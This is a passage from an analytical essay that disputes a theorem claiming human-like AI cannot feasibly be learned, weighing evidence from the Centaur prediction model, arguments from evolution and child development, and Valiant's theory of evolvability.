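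The article also argues that prediction is not explanation. People could predict the tides from tables long before they could explain them, and a huge table that predicted human behaviour would not explain it either. This is a good reason not to treat AI systems as theories of the mind, but the theorem uses a different standard. In AI-by-Learning, a table that matched human behaviour would count as a complete success if it fitted in memory.

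The claim that systems are wrong "in exponentially many situations" does not show that they perform badly, either. If each situation is described by 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible situations. A program that erred in one of every 100,000 would be wrong in about 10²⁵ of them, but it would still be right 99.999% of the time if all situations were equally likely.

The authors' appeal to rigorous testing has a similar problem. They write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", but if every success counts as a sign of a weak test, no result could count against them. A system that fails a demanding test of human-likeness may also still perform well above chance, which is all the theorem requires.

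### Predicting human choices

A 2025 study in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, allows a more direct check. Binz, Akata and colleagues built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. The transcripts recorded more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, and the researchers kept some participants' data out of the training.

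The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice a participant made. For participants outside the training data, the typical (geometric mean) probability was about 64% for Centaur, 57% for models that psychologists designed for the tasks, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Guessing gives 50% when there are two options and less when there are more. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments with altered stories or rules, and in logical reasoning, a domain missing from its training.

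Centaur performed well above chance on a stricter test than the theorem's. If some participants choose each of two options, AI-by-Learning would accept either, because both are behaviours that humans might display. Centaur had to predict which option a given person chose.

Critics doubt that Centaur works like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven, and that it could give reaction times of one millisecond. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced task descriptions with an instruction to choose a particular option, Centaur often still gave the answers that fitted the original task. These results support the view that such systems depart from human behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't show that Centaur fails to beat chance.

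Federico Adolfi, who co-wrote the Ingenia paper, told *Science* that the 160 experiments in the Centaur study are a tiny sample of human cognition. This does limit what the study can establish, since laboratory tasks with a few options are much simpler than most of life. But the Ingenia paper's claim also covers single capacities such as reasoning, and Centaur easily exceeds the near-chance threshold on the tasks that Binz and colleagues tested.

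## The objection that human minds already exist

Every human mind comes from a physical process, so if the Ingenia theorem rules out every feasible way of producing human-like behaviour, it seems to rule out people as well. In a 2024 online discussion of the paper, a reader asked, "If producing an AGI is intractable, why does the human meat-brain exist?"

The objection comes in two versions. The version about evolution runs:

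1. Evolution is a physical process of random mutation and selection, which a computer could in principle simulate.
2. It produced human minds within the history of the Earth.
3. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no feasible method can produce a system that behaves even approximately like a human.
4. So either evolution was not a feasible method or the conclusion is false.

The version about children is closer to the theorem, because children learn partly from human behaviour:

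1. A newborn cannot speak, reason or behave like the adults of any culture.
2. Within 20 years it can, after seeing and taking part in a limited amount of human behaviour.
3. If cognition is computation, as the authors grant, then the child's learning is a computation too.
4. So a feasible method of learning human behaviour exists, and every child uses it.

In mpweiher's Hacker News thread, jebarker called humans "an existence proof that language is learnable through much less data". By common estimates, children hear fewer than 100 million words before their teens, while developers train large language models on trillions.

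Two of the answers given to the reader who asked about the meat-brain were wrong. One was that the paper rules out only the methods known today, but the theorem covers every method. The other was that humans might not meet the definition of AGI either, even though the paper's standard is human behaviour itself. A better answer was that evolution had 60 million years and trillions of creatures, so AGI could be possible but far off. The reader had already considered this and thought that 60 million years still felt too short for an intractable problem.

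### Possible in principle and feasible in practice

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, gave a simpler version of the objection in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2023). He argued that machines that think like humans must be possible because humans are such machines, and they have been "overrunning the landscape" for thousands of years.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-level AI is possible in principle and deny only that anyone can find a suitable program in a reasonable time. Similarly, someone who knows the combination to a lock can open it in seconds, but finding the combination may take years. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They also distinguish what a cognitive system can compute from what scientists can rebuild, and limit their forecast to "the next few decades or so".

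This reply, from the paper itself, is enough to answer Tooby, but it doesn't answer the objection about evolution and children, which concerns the resources needed to arrive at a mind rather than to run one. Elsewhere the paper drops its time limit and states that there is "no way to proceduralise or automate either the creation of minds" or their explanation. Evolution created minds without anyone supervising it, but the paper's main text does not discuss this as a possible counterexample.

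### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, turns the evolutionary version into a dilemma:

1. The Earth is a physical system that produced organisms with human-level language by a physical process.
2. Suppose that producing such organisms is intractable unless P equals NP.
3. Then either P equals NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth.

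A selection effect might make the second option easier to accept. However rare such events are, anyone who wonders about them must live on a planet where one happened. Guerzhoy therefore accepts that a sceptic could believe in the unlikely event without contradiction. But he thinks it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, a doubt he calls "merely somewhat uncommon". He concludes that simply assuming P ≠ NP in arguments about language models may beg the question.

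"Somewhat uncommon" is an understatement. In the 2019 poll he cites, conducted by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought that P and NP differ, as did 99% of those Gasarch counted as experts. Even if P = NP, that would not explain how minds evolved, because the fast methods it implies need not include mutation and selection.

The two options also leave out other possibilities. Intractability concerns how the work required grows as a problem gets larger without limit, whereas the Earth produced minds of one particular size. A computer that checks a billion settings a second can try every setting of a 40-variable formula in about 18 minutes, which requires no luck and has no bearing on whether P equals NP. Producing humans may also be an easy case of a problem that is hard in general, or evolution may have solved a different problem from the one in the theorem.

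So Guerzhoy's dilemma does not refute the theorem, but the first two replies to it do little to defend the paper's conclusion. If one success at a fixed size is compatible with intractability, engineers might have such a success too. If the human case is easy, the theorem's hard cases have no bearing on it. Only the possibility that evolution solved a different problem could protect the paper's conclusion.

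### Evolution is subject to the same limits

Three of the Ingenia authors had already studied evolution as a computational problem in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020). The paper examined theories on which people choose sensible actions quickly because evolution equipped them with simple shortcuts or specialised mental modules. Such a mind is tractable, but the theories rely on evolution to design it.

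The paper defines that design problem formally. Its input includes a set of situations, a set of actions, a score between 0 and 1 for how good the actions are in each situation, and a class of possible mental architectures. The task is to find an architecture whose average score reaches a given threshold, within a limit on its cost. Rich and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for three kinds of architecture: toolboxes of shortcuts, collections of modules, and minds that trade the quality of a decision against the effort of making it. The proofs are reductions from a known NP-hard problem, choosing from a list of three-item groups so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group.

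A mind that always finds the best action by comparing every possibility is easy to evolve, because one short program describes the whole search. But such a mind would take far too long to act.

Rich and colleagues argue that the limits of computation cover random search as well, so they "apply to evolution just the same", even if evolution is random, imperfect and without a goal. They also argue that adding cultural evolution does not get around these limits. This rules out the easiest defence of the Ingenia theorem, that evolution is exempt.

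The 2020 paper only speculates about how minds evolved. It suggests that the world may be "friendly" to cognition, and perhaps to evolution, in that it tends to present tasks that can be solved. It also conjectures that evolution did only part of the work and left minds to configure their own strategies. The paper acknowledges that this is not yet an explanation.

A friendly world is one whose tasks are easier than the worst cases, and Guerzhoy says this may be true of human data. If the world can be friendly to evolution, the Ingenia argument needs some reason to think it is not equally friendly to machine learning.

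### Was evolution imitating anything?

Evolution may have had an easier task than Dr. Ingenia, who has to match behaviour that people already show. Evolution had nothing to match, so any creature that survived and reproduced was a success, and humans are only one of the results. This reply is not in the Ingenia paper, but it may be the best available defence of the paper's argument. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter named cmsj made a similar point, writing that evolution "wasn't trying to learn how to walk". Another, lambdaone, replied that evolution wasn't trying to do anything, yet learning to walk was in some sense exactly what it did.

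The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who helped to found the mathematical theory of learning, gave lambdaone's idea a precise form. In the model of Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, an organism responds to n conditions, each of which is either on or off. An ideal function f gives the most beneficial response to every combination x of conditions, and the organism's actual response is r(x). With the two possible responses written as +1 and −1, the organism's performance is

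Perf(r) = Σ f(x) · r(x) · D(x), summed over all x,

where D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. A perfect organism scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0. In each generation a limited number of mutants compete. A mutant that performs noticeably better replaces the original, and if there is none, a mutant that performs about equally well may do so. A class of functions is evolvable if this process comes close to any f in the class, from any starting point, with a population and a number of generations that grow only polynomially.

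Suppose the ideal rule is "respond if conditions 1 and 4 are both on", and all combinations of the n conditions are equally common. Mutations can add, drop or swap a condition, which gives roughly n² variants, or 10,000 when n is 100. Improvements raise performance enough for selection to detect them, so rules of this kind evolve. Now suppose the rule is "respond if an odd number of the conditions in a certain subset are on". A creature whose subset is wrong by a single condition responds correctly exactly half the time, no better than one whose subset is completely wrong. Selection therefore cannot favor subsets that are closer to the right one, and Valiant shows that such rules cannot evolve efficiently. The proof does not depend on P ≠ NP, so Guerzhoy's first option would not remove this limit.

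A learner that sees individual examples can easily work out the odd-number rule. Valiant proves that everything evolvable is also learnable, because a learner can draw labelled examples, calculate each mutant's performance and simulate selection step by step. Evolution in this model is therefore a weaker form of learning. In *The Learning Power of Evolution*, Feldman and Valiant warn against looking for "some mystical extra power in evolution".

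So evolution can still be a form of learning even though it was not imitating anyone. In the abstract of a later talk, *Biological Evolution as a Form of Learning*, Valiant (2013) describes the targets as "the functions of highest fitness" and the examples as the organism's experiences.

Part of the reply still holds, though. To copy evolution, a learner would need to know how well each response served survival, but a record of human behaviour contains neither that information nor the intermediate steps. Valiant suggests that complex mechanisms evolved in stages, with earlier stages and the environment making each new target reachable. Evolution could build circuits of any complexity this way, provided that each new layer was useful on its own, but Dr. Ingenia sees only the final layer. Evolution's success therefore does not prove that learning from human behaviour is feasible.

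But this reply defends the theorem only by narrowing what it implies about AGI. Engineers can also train systems by trial and reward, which provides feedback more like evolution's. If the theorem does not apply to evolution because evolution relied on consequences rather than records of human behaviour, it may not apply to this kind of training either.

Valiant's model does not settle how minds evolved. Nobody has shown that a human mind is evolvable as the model defines the term. Valiant leaves open whether biological evolution has powers that the model lacks, but conjectures that any such powers would still be limited to what is learnable.

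### What children start with

The natural reply to the version about children is that no child starts from nothing, though the paper again does not make this reply itself. Tooby writes that evolution packed the brain with "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics". Valiant likewise regards an organism's knowledge as what its ancestors learned over billions of years plus what it has learned since conception. On this view, childhood is the last stage of a very long computation, and its speed is little evidence of how much computation the whole process took. On the Hacker News thread, jiggawatts marvelled that a gazelle a few days old can outrun a cheetah, and tirant replied that evolution had needed about 3.5 billion years to produce the first walking animals.

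This is a good answer to anyone who thinks children show that learning from scratch is easy. However, Dr. Ingenia may also start with the built-in structure of a newborn's brain, and children show that a method with that structure works on human data.

That structure is also more than a stored copy of adult behaviour, since a child adopted across the world at birth grows up speaking the language of its new home, and could have learned any of about 7,000 languages. Children can thus handle a whole family of human distributions, which is strong evidence that a learner with the right inductive bias can learn them. This does not contradict the theorem as proved, because no child could learn to decode Hirahara's scrambled secrets.

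The authors could still argue that finding the newborn's structure is the intractable part. But the genome roughly limits how much of that structure can be inherited. As jiggawatts pointed out, it has only about three billion base pairs, which is 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only some of it concerns the brain. The structure may still be hard to find, but engineers can study working brains, while evolution had to produce them without an example to copy.

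### What evolution could afford

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Suppose that 10³⁰ cells were alive at any time and that each divided once a year. Evolution would then have had about 5 × 10³⁹ trials, enough to try every string of about 130 bits. A search that needed 2³⁰⁰ trials would have been hopeless for evolution, as it would be for any future computer. Since minds did evolve, the process that produced them can't have needed that many trials, unless the Earth was extraordinarily lucky.

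Repeating evolution's search could still take far more computation than engineers can manage. A computer that does a billion billion steps a second completes about 10²⁷ steps in 30 years. Even if simulating one cell division took a single step, which is far too optimistic, repeating all of evolution's trials in that time would take about five trillion such computers. This is the strongest argument for the paper's position, and for the reply about 60 million years and trillions of creatures. It is consistent with both the existence of people and a forecast limited to the next few decades.

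That argument, however, depends on engineers needing nearly as much computation as evolution did. The theorem gives no reason to think they would, because NP-hardness doesn't determine how much computation a problem of a fixed size takes. Most of evolution's trials were divisions of microbes, which had no brains to improve. A learning algorithm can also use its errors on individual examples, while selection in Valiant's model responds only to the total score. Van Rooij and Guest's claim that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI this way is harder still to defend. It requires engineers to be slower than random mutation and selection, since the sun has about five billion years left, slightly longer than evolution took to produce people.
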